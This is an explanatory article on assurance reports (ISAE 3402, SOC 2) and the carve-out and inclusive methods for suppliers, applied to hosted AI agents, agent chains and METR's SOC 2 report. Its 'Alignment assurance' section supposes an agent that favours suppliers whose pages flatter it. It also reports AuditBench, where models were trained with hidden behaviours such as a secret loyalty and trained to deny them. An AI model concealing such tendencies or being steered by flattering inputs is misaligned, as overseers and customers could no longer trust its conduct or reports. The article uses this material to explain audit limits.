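# Carve-out and inclusive assurance for externally hosted AI agents

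## What are assurance reports, hosted AI agents and agent chains?

An assurance report gives the opinion of an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, on another organisation's account of itself, so that outsiders can rely on that account with more confidence. Since the early 1990s, companies have used one family of these reports to judge outside services such as payroll processors and data centres. Those services usually have suppliers of their own, and the auditor can either include a supplier's controls in the examination (the inclusive method) or leave them out (the carve-out method). AI agents now raise the same choice, because an agent can carry out a customer's task on somebody else's computers and pass part of it to agents that other companies run.

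### Why customers want an independent report

A company that outsources a task still answers for the result. In *Replacing SAS 70* (Journal of Accountancy, 2010), Judith Sherinsky of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, gives the example of a health insurer that hires a firm to process claims. The firm applies the insurer's rules on who is eligible and how much to pay, then sends back totals that go straight into the insurer's accounts. The insurer's auditor could visit the firm and test its procedures, but the firm may serve many insurers whose auditors all want to do the same. So the firm hires one auditor and gives copies of that auditor's report to all of them.

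A customer needs such a report more when it can check less for itself. Sherinsky contrasted directed and discretionary brokerage accounts. In a directed account, the customer orders each trade, keeps its own record and compares that record with the broker's statements. In a discretionary account, the customer gives the broker written guidelines, and the broker trades without asking. The customer then has no record of its own to compare with the broker's confirmations and statements. A company that gives an AI agent a goal and a budget is much closer to the holder of a discretionary account.

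In the standards, the *service organisation* performs the service, and the *user entity* (from here on, the customer) uses it and reads the report. The *service auditor* examines the service organisation and gives the opinion. A *subservice organisation* is a supplier that performs part of the service for the service organisation and whose controls matter to the result.

The service organisation hires the service auditor. Its managers write the description of the system that the auditor examines, along with a written statement that the description is fair. The customer therefore reads a report it did not commission, about a scope it probably did not choose. The international standard for these engagements, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), gives the customer some protection. The auditor must turn down an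 engagement whose scope is so narrow that the report is unlikely to be useful to customers. If managers ask midway to drop an objective because the opinion on it is likely to be bad, the auditor should not treat that as a reasonable justification.

### Controls, objectives and reasonable assurance

A *control* is a policy or procedure that an organisation uses to limit a risk, and a *control objective* is the control's purpose. In an example from ISAE 3402, the risk is that somebody records a transaction at the wrong amount or in the wrong period, and the objective is to record the amount and period correctly. Software that rejects invoices with no matching order would serve this objective, as would a monthly review by a second employee. The service organisation normally writes the objectives, and the auditor judges whether they are reasonable and complete. The auditor's opinion covers only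 those objectives, so the auditor does not test for risks that fall outside them.

The auditor aims for *reasonable assurance*. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the general standard on which ISAE 3402 builds, explains the term through "engagement risk", the chance that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion about an account that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and then states a positive opinion, for example that the controls worked. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states only that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest a material error.

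Reasonable assurance is less than certainty because auditors test samples, people can bypass controls or apply them badly, and most of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Under ISAE 3000, auditors weigh risk using professional judgement, so a reader cannot convert a clean opinion into a confidence level such as 95%. In a report on controls, the auditor obtains reasonable assurance that the controls themselves gave reasonable assurance that the service organisation met its objectives. An auditor can therefore give a clean opinion even if there were some individual failures.

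The two types of report differ in how much the auditor has tested. In a *type 1* report, the auditor gives an opinion, as of one date, on whether the description matches the real system and whether the controls would meet the objectives if people followed them. A *type 2* report covers a period, and the auditor adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. Under ISAE 3402, the period is ordinarily at least six months. The auditor must also list the tests and their results, including every deviation, even where the objective was met.

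A type 1 report gives no assurance that the service organisation achieved any objective, because the auditor has not tested the controls in use. A type 2 report does give that assurance, but only for the past. The auditor must warn readers against projecting the result into later periods, and has no duty to test anything after signing. The auditor also cannot use last year's good results to justify less testing this year.

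### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

The first American standard for these reports was Statement on Auditing Standards no. 70 (SAS 70), which dates from 1992. It applied only to controls that bear on customers' financial statements, though many accountants also used it for reports on matters such as privacy. In 2010, the Journal of Accountancy reported, the AICPA's standards board split it into SSAE 16, for service auditors, and a separate standard for the auditors of service organisations' customers. The board modelled SSAE 16 on ISAE 3402, which was itself based substantially on SAS 70. SSAE 16 and ISAE 3402 both took effect for periods ending on or after 15 June 2011. Countries have since adopted ISAE 3402 through national editions such as the Australian AUASB's *ASAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation* (2017).

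SSAE 16 still left no standard report for customers concerned about security. The AICPA filled the gap with a set of reports called SOC, which the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) introduced to the profession. *SOC 1* is the successor to SAS 70 and concerns controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, so it is the American counterpart of an ISAE 3402 report. *SOC 2* covers whichever of five subjects managers choose: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor applies a published list, the Trust Services criteria, instead of objectives written by the service organisation. Both SOC 1 and SOC 2 come in type 1 and type 2 versions, although SOC 2 type 2 had no accepted minimum period when the AICPA launched it. A *SOC 3* report covers the same subjects as SOC 2 in a short form that anyone may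 read, without the auditor's tests and results.

These reports are not certificates. In 2010, Sherinsky corrected companies that called themselves "SAS 70 certified", explaining that the reports exist so that a knowledgeable reader can work through the detail and decide what it means for a particular customer. Bourke (2016), in *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC*, added that a report helps a customer assess its risk, but the customer remains responsible for that risk.

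SOC once stood for "service organization controls", according to an archived copy of the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page, but now stands for "system and organization controls". Technology vendors now promise "fast and easy" reports, and the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* described the doubts about credibility that followed. The AICPA has posted a notice on the current version of its page that it is looking into anonymous allegations against one compliance vendor. It has also proposed changes to the Trust Services criteria, with comments open until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

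### Hosted agents and their suppliers

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used systems and required each to have four properties. A system had to work with little human oversight and make decisions that matter; pursue a high-level goal by planning, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions; change things in the world through its tools; and handle vague requests across a range of related tasks. An *externally hosted agent* is an agent that works for a customer but runs on infrastructure the customer does not operate.

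Outsiders can find out little about such agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. They used public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, so some companies may well have run tests that they never published, but those tests are not much use to a customer deciding whether to buy.

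Behind the agent stand suppliers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an agent as a coordinating "wrapper" that draws on a language-model provider and on tools, each an independent service. With agents that call other agents, there are three kinds of supplier to keep apart:

- A *host or tool* performs a defined operation on request, such as storing a file, running a program or looking up a company's registration number. SOC reports grew up around services like this.
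- A *model developer* trains the language model that chooses the agent's next step. Its training decisions affect what the agent tends to do in every task. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 index relied on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini.
- A *partner agent* is an agent run by another organisation that the hosted agent calls to do part of a task. It receives a goal, picks its own steps, and may call further agents.

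Agents that pass work to one another across two or more organisations form an *agent chain*.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer hires provider A's purchasing agent to buy pumps. The manufacturer sets a spending limit and forbids any supplier under sanctions. A's agent runs on lab M's model and on cloud host H. It collects quotes, then sends the names of the likely suppliers to partner B's supplier-vetting agent, which accepts or rejects each one. If B's agent lacks records for some country, it may choose another agent, C, at run time and pass the check to it. The manufacturer has a contract only with A. A has contracts with M, H and B, and may not learn that C took part until after the order has gone out, if at all.

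| Party | Part in the purchase | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Sets the goal, the budget and the limits | Customer |
| Provider A | Runs the purchasing agent | Service organisation |
| Cloud host H | Runs the computers that A's agent uses | Subservice organisation (host) |
| Lab M | Supplies the model behind A's agent | Subservice organisation (model developer) |
| Partner B | Runs the supplier-vetting agent | Subservice organisation (partner agent) |
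| Agent C | Does a check for B's agent, if B's agent picks it | Supplier to B (further partner agent) |

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* would give A's agent the job of rejecting false results from its tools and shielding the user from harm, while the user bears final responsibility for relying on the whole chain. This works well enough for a tool, because A can check an exchange rate, for example, against a second source. B's verdict on a pump supplier is harder to check, since A pays for it because A cannot easily reach the verdict itself.

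### Alignment assurance

Suppose A has a clean SOC 2 type 2 report on security and processing integrity. The manufacturer would know that A limits who can change the agent's instructions, reviews software updates and keeps its records in order. It would know much less about whether the agent, when spending a budget unsupervised, tends to buy the best pumps within the limits or does something else, such as favouring suppliers whose web pages flatter the agent.

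*Alignment assurance* addresses that second matter. It means justified confidence, based on independently examined evidence, that an AI system pursues the intended goals and respects the intended limits, including when unobserved. The wording follows the engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved (quoted in a presentation by NCC Group, 2026). The claim in a SOC report is about an organisation's controls, while the claim in alignment assurance is about how a system tends to behave. A careful company can still run an agent with a bad tendency, and a careless company may happen to run one that behaves well.

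The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* counts evidence about how people developed a system, such as good controls over training and updates, alongside evidence about the product itself. The guidance explains that evidence about the product is hard to get because an autonomous system is valuable for responding to situations that nobody anticipated, and nobody can test all of those in advance. Under ISAE 3402, evidence that an automated control exists and is soundly designed may also serve as evidence that it worked all year, given adequate controls over program changes, because ordinary IT processing is consistent. Auditors often use this shortcut for software, but it does not help much with an agent that plans its own steps, because the agent may treat two similar orders quite differently.

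In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well current methods reveal hidden tendencies in language models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 concealed behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and 58.0% using the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. The gains largely disappeared on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession.

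These figures probably overstate an auditor's chances in one respect, since the investigation started from the premise that there was something to find and allowed ten tries at naming it. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones far outperform. The researchers also planted the behaviours deliberately, so the rates may not apply to habits that arise by accident. In a SOC engagement, an auditor can check whether managers approved new user accounts by drawing a sample and counting the exceptions, but no comparable procedure exists for detecting a secret loyalty.

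Finding suitable criteria is another difficulty. Without them, any conclusion is open to "individual interpretation and misunderstanding", according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISAE 3000. SOC 2 has a published list of criteria, but the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reported no comprehensive framework for AI systems. For these systems, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware described a "scope negotiation" that starts from the vendor's own view of its risks. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expected engagements on how a system functions to take place mostly at developers, and engagements at companies that deploy AI to look more at governance.

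*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance that cover both AI systems and company practices. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, with access to several versions of the model and some internal information. At the highest level, they verify continuously, using methods designed to catch active deception. In the purchasing case, A could open its own records to such an auditor but would need M's and B's consent to open theirs.

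## How do the carve-out and inclusive methods work?

The two methods differ mainly in that only the inclusive method depends on the supplier's cooperation. The service organisation's managers choose the method, and Schneider Downs, an American accounting firm, notes that they can choose separately for each supplier. One report may therefore include a sister company and carve out a cloud host.

### Which suppliers count

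A payroll company buys coffee, background checks on new staff and cloud computing, but it probably has to choose between the carve-out and inclusive methods only for the cloud computing. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISAE 3402, the choice arises only if the supplier's part of the service is likely to matter to the customers' control over their financial reporting. Under SOC 2, it arises if the service organisation needs the supplier's controls to work, along with its own, to keep its commitments.

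Fieldguide, a company that sells software to audit firms, applies this test to payroll software running on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The software company cannot keep its promises about security and uptime unless Amazon protects its data centres and keeps them running, so AWS is a subservice organisation. The firm that runs background checks on new recruits is an ordinary vendor, however large its contract, because the payroll system does not depend on that firm's controls. In doubtful cases, Fieldguide also asks whether readers need a description of the supplier's service to understand the system.

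American guidance has made this distinction clearer. The AICPA's guide for SOC 1 auditors used to define "vendor" separately, but the 2023 edition dropped the definition. A provider now either is or is not a subservice organisation, according to Forvis Mazars' *2024 SOC 1 Updates Considerations* (2024). The 2025 edition gives the question even more attention, according to EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting*. EY advises that online software, IT tools and cloud systems often deserve consideration as subservice organisations.

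Whether a supplier counts as a subservice organisation depends on what the service organisation has promised. Suppose provider A, which runs the purchasing agent, promises only that outsiders cannot read its customers' orders. A can keep that promise only if cloud host H's locks and access rules work, so H is a subservice organisation. The promise does not depend on whether partner B vets pump suppliers accurately, so A could treat B as an ordinary vendor as long as the names it sends to B are not confidential. If A also promises that no order will go to a company under sanctions, it needs B's vetting to work, and B becomes a subservice organisation. Managers who promise less may therefore have fewer suppliers to report on.

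### Describing the supplier's work

Under either method, the service organisation has to describe what the supplier does. Paragraph 21(d) of ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the description is adequate, including whether it identifies which method was used. For a carve-out, managers need only identify the functions the supplier performs and can leave out how it processes the work and what controls it has. For an inclusive report, they have to list the supplier's controls separately from their own.

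PCAOB's *AU Section 9324 Service Organizations*, an interpretation that the American audit regulator has since replaced, justified this disclosure on the grounds that customers and their auditors need to know that another organisation is handling their transactions. It did not ordinarily require the service organisation to name the supplier. But if the supplier's work was significant and managers did not disclose it at all, the auditor might have to give a qualified opinion, which states an exception, or an adverse one.

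SOC reports still vary in whether they name subservice organisations. The accounting firm CBIZ's *2024 SOC Benchmark Report*, a study of 193 SOC reports, recommends that companies give customers a full list of these organisations, although no rule requires one. It also suggests that readers ask why if a report does not name them.

### Where the boundary falls

Under the carve-out method, paragraph 9(a) of ISAE 3402 excludes the supplier's control objectives and controls from both the description and the auditor's work, but includes the service organisation's monitoring of the supplier. If A carves out B, the auditor examines how A monitors B, but not how B's agent vets a pump supplier. A might re-check a sample of B's verdicts every month or, as in the standard's example, review an assurance report on B's controls.

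Under the inclusive method, which paragraph 9(g) defines, B's objectives and controls go into A's description and into the auditor's examination.

The choice of method can also change the list of objectives. Under the PCAOB interpretation, an inclusive report had to contain every objective that a customer's auditor would expect the two organisations to achieve together. A carve-out report contained only the objectives that the service organisation's own controls served. A carve-out report on A could therefore omit an objective such as "every supplier passes a sanctions check", and the auditor could then give a clean opinion on the shorter list.

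American practice now deals with part of this problem through the complementary subservice-organisation control, or CSOC, a term that ISAE 3402 does not define. Schneider Downs' *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* explains that a carved-out supplier's control is a CSOC when it is necessary, in combination with the service organisation's controls, to achieve an objective or meet a Trust Services criterion. Under SSAE 18, the standard that replaced SSAE 16, a fair description includes the CSOCs that managers assumed when they designed their own controls. Accounting Today's *Recodifying SOC reports* gives the example of a company that keeps its computers in somebody else's data centre and normally assumes that the owner has certain controls in place. (The equivalent assumption about customers is the complementary user-entity control, or CUEC.)

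A CSOC is only an assumption, because the auditor has not checked that B carries out the control. It is still useful in writing, since a customer who reads that A expects B to update its sanctions lists daily knows what to ask B. CBIZ counted about ten CSOCs per report on average. Marcum's *The Evolution Of SOC Reporting* (2025), an article on the CBIZ study, advises readers to be wary of reports that list none, since the service organisation may not be overseeing its suppliers properly. The SOC 2 description criteria may change soon, as Journal of Accountancy's *A&A Focus recap* reports that the AICPA has published proposed updates.

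### What the auditor tests in a carve-out

When a supplier is carved out, the auditor examines how the service organisation monitors it and decides whether that monitoring is appropriate. The monitoring often centres on reviewing the supplier's SOC report. According to Fieldguide, a proper review requires someone at the service organisation to find the parts of the report that matter. This takes time when a large cloud company's report runs to several hundred pages and the service organisation uses only a few of the products it covers. Exceptions in products it doesn't use are irrelevant, but it may have to add a control of its own if there is an exception in a product it depends on.

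The reviewer then matches each CSOC to a control in the supplier's report. If A assumes that H restricts physical access to its data centres, but H's auditor covered only passwords and permissions, nothing in H's report supports A's assumption. The reviewer also checks what the report assumes about H's customers, including A. If it assumes that customers manage their own encryption keys, A needs a working control for managing its keys.

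H's report may also end before A's, for example in September when A's runs to December. For the missing months, A can ask H for a *bridge letter*, in which H's managers state that nothing material has changed. Auditors don't give an opinion on bridge letters, and Fieldguide warns that if the gap is too long, A's auditor has to proceed as if H had no report.

All of this gives the auditor indirect evidence about the supplier. If the auditor finds that A's compliance officer read B's report, noted two exceptions and followed them up, that is good evidence that A was careful. Evidence about whether B's controls worked has to come from B's auditor or, if B has no report, from what A can observe from outside. B's report may also carve out B's own suppliers, and A then has to decide how far down the supply chain to look.

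### What the inclusive method demands

In an inclusive engagement, the auditor treats the supplier much like a second service organisation. Paragraph A4 of ISAE 3402 extends the standard's requirements to the supplier's services. The supplier's managers must accept responsibility for their part of the description, have a reasonable basis for their written statement about it, and identify the risks to their objectives. Schneider Downs explains that American auditors also need a signed representation letter from the supplier's managers. The auditor tests the supplier's controls and reports the results alongside those for the service organisation's controls.

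The main practical limit on the inclusive method, also set out in paragraph A4, is that it is generally feasible only if the two organisations are related or their contract provides for it. A parent company can tell a subsidiary to let the auditor in, but A has no such power over a large cloud host. If A's contract with B does not mention audits, B can refuse. Under the PCAOB interpretation, the auditor should likewise determine whether the supplier will provide the evidence and the letter, because the supplier is generally not the auditor's client.

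Inclusive reports can differ in how much of the auditor's work took place at the supplier. Under the same interpretation, the auditor's procedures could include tests at the supplier or tests of the service organisation's controls over the supplier's activities. The second kind of test is close to what an auditor does in a carve-out, so a reader of an inclusive report still needs to check which tests the auditor performed and where.

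If the supplier refuses access after the work has begun, paragraph A12 of ISAE 3402 allows for a change from the inclusive method to a carve-out. The service organisation may ask for the change, and the auditor may accept the organisation's inability to arrange access as a reasonable justification. The standard is much stricter about dropping a control objective because the opinion on it is likely to be bad. An auditor may struggle to tell the two situations apart, because a supplier with weak controls has good reason to refuse access and need not explain why. The report has to identify the method used, but its required contents under ISAE 3402 do not include a notice that the method changed during the work.

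According to Schneider Downs, a carve-out makes sense when the supplier has its own SOC report that managers can review, or when it will not commit to taking part. The inclusive method makes sense when no such report exists and the supplier is willing to take part, or when the supplier does so much of the work that a report without it would be of little use. Fieldguide argues that leaving out a supplier with such a large role can make the description unfair and put the opinion at risk.

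These considerations can conflict when a small supplier performs the central part of a service but has never paid for a SOC report. Customers would most like to see that supplier included, but it may have the least time and money for an audit.

### How the opinion is worded

Paragraph 53(c)(iv) of ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to identify the supplier's activities and state whether the report uses the carve-out or inclusive method. For a carve-out report, the auditor must state that the description excludes the supplier's control objectives and controls and that the auditor's procedures did not extend to them. For an inclusive report, the auditor must state that the description includes them and that the procedures did extend to them.

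The PCAOB interpretation illustrates the difference with an imaginary trust company that hires another firm to run its computer processing. In the inclusive version, the auditor names both companies in the scope paragraph and gives an opinion on the controls of both. In the carve-out version, the auditor adds a few sentences to the scope paragraph, including "Our examination did not extend to controls of the computer processing service organization." The rest of the report keeps its standard wording, so a customer who read only the opinion would not learn that the processing firm's controls were excluded.

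American auditors now also state the limitation in the opinion itself when the service organisation relies on CSOCs. They conclude that the service organisation's controls would work if the supplier applied the controls that the service organisation assumed it would.

### How often companies use each method

No official count of how often each method is used appears to be public, but CBIZ has published figures from its own collection of reports. Its 2024 study covered 120 SOC 1 and 73 SOC 2 reports, and 89.6% of the 193 involved at least one subservice organisation. Of those, 96% used only carve-outs, 4% combined the two methods, and none used the inclusive method alone. The combined reports, about seven in all, each involved a parent company and its subsidiary. The previous year's figures were similar. CBIZ's *2023 SOC Benchmark Study* covered 154 reports, of which 82% involved subservice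 organisations, and 95% of those used carve-outs.

CBIZ does not present its collection as a random sample of the market, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap between the methods is so wide that the broad picture is probably right, and it fits the limit in paragraph A4. CBIZ says the inclusive method is rare because a company like Amazon cannot realistically take part in every client's audit. Fieldguide adds that the profession's reviewers of audit firms' work rate inclusive engagements as higher risk. The inclusive method remains official, and AICPA's guide for SOC 1 auditors, *Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization*, still explains how to report under it.

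How much a carve-out matters depends on which subservice organisation it excludes. CBIZ's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting* (2025) remarks that a customer may take on less risk when Amazon provides the hosting than when an unknown cloud company does. The average report in the 2024 study had 2.8 subservice organisations, and one had 14.

### A worked example: METR's report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit with about 30 staff that studies catastrophic risks from AI systems that can act on their own. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a public SOC 2 type 1 report on the platform METR uses to run automated evaluations of AI models. It covers only security and describes the platform as of 1 August 2025. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed it on 16 December. METR hosts the platform on AWS, which the report carves out.

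The report contains two CSOCs:

- AWS maintains physical security at the data centres that host METR's systems.
- AWS destroys the physical equipment behind those systems at the end of its life.

Each corresponds to one of the Trust Services criteria. METR assigns the whole criterion on physical access to AWS and lists no controls of its own for it. It shares the criterion on disposal with AWS and has its own procedures for deleting data and wiping devices. Because managers do not write the SOC 2 criteria, the carve-out has not shortened the list of criteria here, and a reader can see exactly which ones depend on AWS.

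METR's monitoring of AWS is inside the boundary. Its managers review AWS's SOC 2 report at least once a year, analyse the risk of relying on AWS and monitor the service in daily use. METR's report is type 1, so the auditor did not test whether the monitoring worked in practice. For a type 2 report, the auditor could have asked for last year's review and checked what METR did about any exceptions.

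The auditor concludes that the design of METR's controls would give reasonable assurance that METR meets its security commitments, provided that those controls operated effectively on 1 August and that AWS applied the complementary controls. The auditor gives no opinion on whether either condition held. A reader can look into whether AWS applied its controls by obtaining AWS's own SOC 2 report, as METR does.

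OpenAI and Hugging Face appear instead in a table of the software that METR uses, which also lists Slack and a password manager. The table describes OpenAI as an "AI tool" and Hugging Face as a way to access AI models and datasets. METR does not present either company as a subservice organisation, and neither has any CSOCs. This is consistent with the dependency test if METR can keep its security commitments without relying on particular controls at the two companies. The classification takes some judgement. The same table includes Auth0, which handles identity and access management, and another auditor might have wanted to discuss whether Auth0 should count as a subservice organisation.

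The security criteria concern unauthorised access, system changes, incidents and similar matters, so the auditor's opinion does not cover the validity of METR's AI evaluations. The auditor did not examine whether a high score means that a model really has the ability being tested, or whether the model behind an AI company's interface was the version METR believed it was testing. If METR had added processing integrity, the SOC 2 subject that deals with complete and accurate processing, the auditor might also have examined whether the platform ran and recorded each evaluation correctly. That would still not have shown whether the evaluation measured the right thing.

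This is normal practice and no fault of METR's. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide includes a model report for carve-outs with complementary subservice organisation controls (CSOCs), titled *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*. All 73 SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's 2024 study covered security, but only 13.7% covered processing integrity. METR's security report helps the organisations that share confidential information with METR judge how well it protects that information. Readers can judge the quality of METR's evaluations from its research.

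### An examination without carve-outs

The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination does not offer the carve-out method. In this examination, an auditor examines an organisation's whole programme for managing cybersecurity risk. According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, managers are responsible for every control in the programme, including those a third party performs, and their description must address all of them. They must also state whether the controls were effective in achieving the organisation's cybersecurity objectives.

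If METR commissioned this examination for its whole organisation, the guards at AWS's data centres would count as controls in METR's own programme. METR would have to cover them in its description and take responsibility for them in its statement, and could not leave them to AWS's auditor.

The rule suits the readers of cybersecurity reports, which, unlike SOC 2 reports, are open to anyone, including investors and analysts. Most of these readers have no practical way to obtain AWS's report and match it against METR's. A cybersecurity report makes a broader claim but gives less detail, because it omits the list of tests and results included in a SOC 2 type 2 report. Managers can still limit the examination to one system or business unit, but they remain responsible for third parties' controls within that scope.

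Making managers responsible for a supplier's controls does not give their auditor a right to inspect the supplier. Without that right in its contracts, an organisation would presumably still depend on suppliers' reports and its own monitoring, which is much the same evidence a carve-out produces. But its managers would have to decide whether that evidence was strong enough to support a claim about the whole programme, and the auditor would have to decide whether to agree.

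## What is left to the customer, and does the customer do it?

A payroll provider may pay someone who has left the customer's staff even if all of its own controls work properly and its auditor examines every supplier. The provider knows who has left only if the customer tells it. If the customer's personnel office forgets to report a resignation, the provider will keep paying the former employee, even though it calculates the salary and tax correctly and pays on time.

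### Controls that the customer supplies

Telling the provider when staff leave is a complementary user-entity control (CUEC). Paragraph 9(b) of ISAE 3402, as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, defines a CUEC as a control that the service organisation assumes its customers will carry out. If a stated objective depends on that control, the service organisation has to identify it in its description.

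The auditor checks that the description covers the CUECs adequately but does not test them; testing them would mean visiting the customers. Under paragraph 53(c)(iii), the auditor must state in the report that the CUECs were not tested and that the service organisation can achieve its objectives only if they work along with its own controls. A clean opinion therefore depends partly on work by the customer that the auditor has not seen.

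A customer that carries out every listed CUEC may still miss something, because the list covers only the controls needed to meet the stated objectives. In the purchasing case, if provider A's report has no objective about sanctions, A has no duty to warn the manufacturer that it should screen suppliers itself. A could also ask too much of the manufacturer by listing "the customer reviews every vetting decision" as a CUEC, which would return the hardest part of the job to the manufacturer. Since the auditor does not evaluate the design of CUECs, a control that few customers could perform may stay on the list unless the auditor declines the whole engagement as unlikely to be useful.

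### How a careful customer reads a report

Managers write one description for all their customers, and under paragraph 16(c) it may leave out details that matter to only one of them. Each customer has to work out how well the report fits its own use.

The manufacturer first checks that A's report covers the purchasing agent, not only an older product, and that the objectives or criteria include what the manufacturer is worried about. It compares the report's period with the months in which it used the agent. It assigns each CUEC to a named employee and asks for evidence that the employee does the work. If A has carved out cloud host H, model developer M and partner B, the manufacturer asks for reports on them and compares those with the CSOCs, the controls that A assumes they perform. If the auditor found exceptions, the manufacturer asks A what went wrong, what A has changed and whether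 the fault affected any of the manufacturer's orders.

Customers also have reason to check how the auditor tested the controls. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns them about auditors who mostly ask staff whether a control works and inspect little evidence, and about tests of a single item. An auditor who inspects one security alert learns that the monitoring software is running, but not whether staff dealt with its alerts throughout the year. KPMG sells these examinations and so has an interest in customers demanding thorough ones, but the advice seems sound.

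When a service affects a customer's accounts, the international standard ISA 402 requires the customer's own auditor to find out whether the customer has put the relevant CUECs in place, and to test them before relying on a type 2 report. If the report carves out a supplier whose work matters to the accounts, the auditor has to apply ISA 402 to that supplier too. Under a footnote in ISAE 3402, the auditor who examines A also counts as a customer's auditor in relation to B, because A is B's customer.

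The American counterparts are the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, for audits the PCAOB oversees, and the AICPA's *AU-C 402 Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization*, which guides only customers' auditors. Under AS 2601, the customer's auditor remains responsible for weighing the evidence in the service auditor's report and deciding how far that evidence reduces the risk in the customer's accounts.

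All of these standards concern audits of financial statements. A customer that relies on a SOC 2 security report does not ordinarily have a second auditor who must test its CUECs. The manufacturer's auditor would care whether A's agent records purchases at the right amount, but would have less reason to ask whether it leaks the list of likely suppliers.

### What inspectors have found

Customers rarely publish what they do with a SOC report, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from inspections of their auditors. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) describes public companies that used a service organisation to process and record their revenue. Their auditors relied on controls over the data that came back but did not test the CUECs specified in the SOC report. In another example, an auditor used figures from a benefit plan's recordkeeper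 without checking that they were accurate and complete.

The PCAOB's examples come from its 2021 and 2022 inspections, but auditors had been told about CUECs before then. In December 2017, the Center for Audit Quality (2017), an American group for public-company auditors, asked auditors of brokers to consider which CUECs mattered and whether they worked.

It is hard to tell how common the failure is, because the PCAOB gave no separate number for CUECs. About 17% of the comment forms that inspectors sent to audit firms in each of those two years involved weak testing of data and reports, but that figure includes data that companies produced themselves. According to Accounting Today, the PCAOB's report on the 2023 inspections listed the use of SOC 1 reports among the topics with persistently high or rising deficiencies.

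PCAOB's *Annual Report on the Interim Inspection Program* (2025) gives more detailed counts for the following year, which make the problem look smaller. Inspectors reviewed the revenue work in 97 audits of brokers and recorded two failures to test information from a service organisation, compared with 27 failures to test whether the revenue was accurate. In 29 examinations of brokers' compliance reports, they recorded ten failures to test controls over the information that other important controls rely on, but that category covers both the brokers' own information and information from service organisations. The PCAOB mainly selects audits it considers risky, so none of these figures is a rate for the whole industry.

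More recent inspection results are better overall. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) puts the number of audits at 103 and lists revenue, evaluating audit results and journal entries as the areas with the most deficiencies. The largest firms' inspection results for public companies also improved sharply between the 2024 and 2025 cycles, although CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) found the change surprising enough to question. These totals cover every kind of fault, so the trend for outside services may be different.

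Even a precise figure would measure what auditors do and give only indirect evidence of what customers do. A company may tell its payroll provider about every leaver on the same day, even if its auditor never checks. But if auditors sometimes skip testing CUECs despite a written duty to test them, customers with no such duty probably don't always carry them out.

### A breach through a supplier's supplier

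In August 2025, attackers used access tokens they had stolen from Drift, a website chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. They took the text of customer support cases from one of those companies, Cloudflare, which provides network and security services to websites. Cloudflare told its customers to treat any password or key they had put in a support case as compromised. Those customers had contracts with Cloudflare, but many had probably never heard of Drift.

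A SOC 2 report on a company in Cloudflare's position would probably not have warned its customers. Managers could reasonably class a chat tool as an ordinary vendor, because the main service does not seem to depend on the tool's controls. The report could then be entirely accurate and still not cover the way the attackers got in. More testing by the same auditor would not help, because the weakness is outside the report's scope.

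Customers' own habits affected how much was exposed. A customer that had never put a key in a support case had no key to replace, whether or not it knew that Drift existed. The companies that connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts could also choose how much data the connection could reach, and a narrower connection would have exposed less.

### When the audit itself is weak

A customer can do everything right and still be misled if the auditor barely tested the controls the report covers. Accountants have argued about this risk for most of 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors that help companies prepare for a SOC 2 examination, some of which promise results in weeks or hours. The software connects to a company's systems and collects evidence automatically. Most vendors cannot sign the report because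 they are not accounting firms, so some refer their clients to a network of firms that can. These vendors advertise thousands of reports a year.

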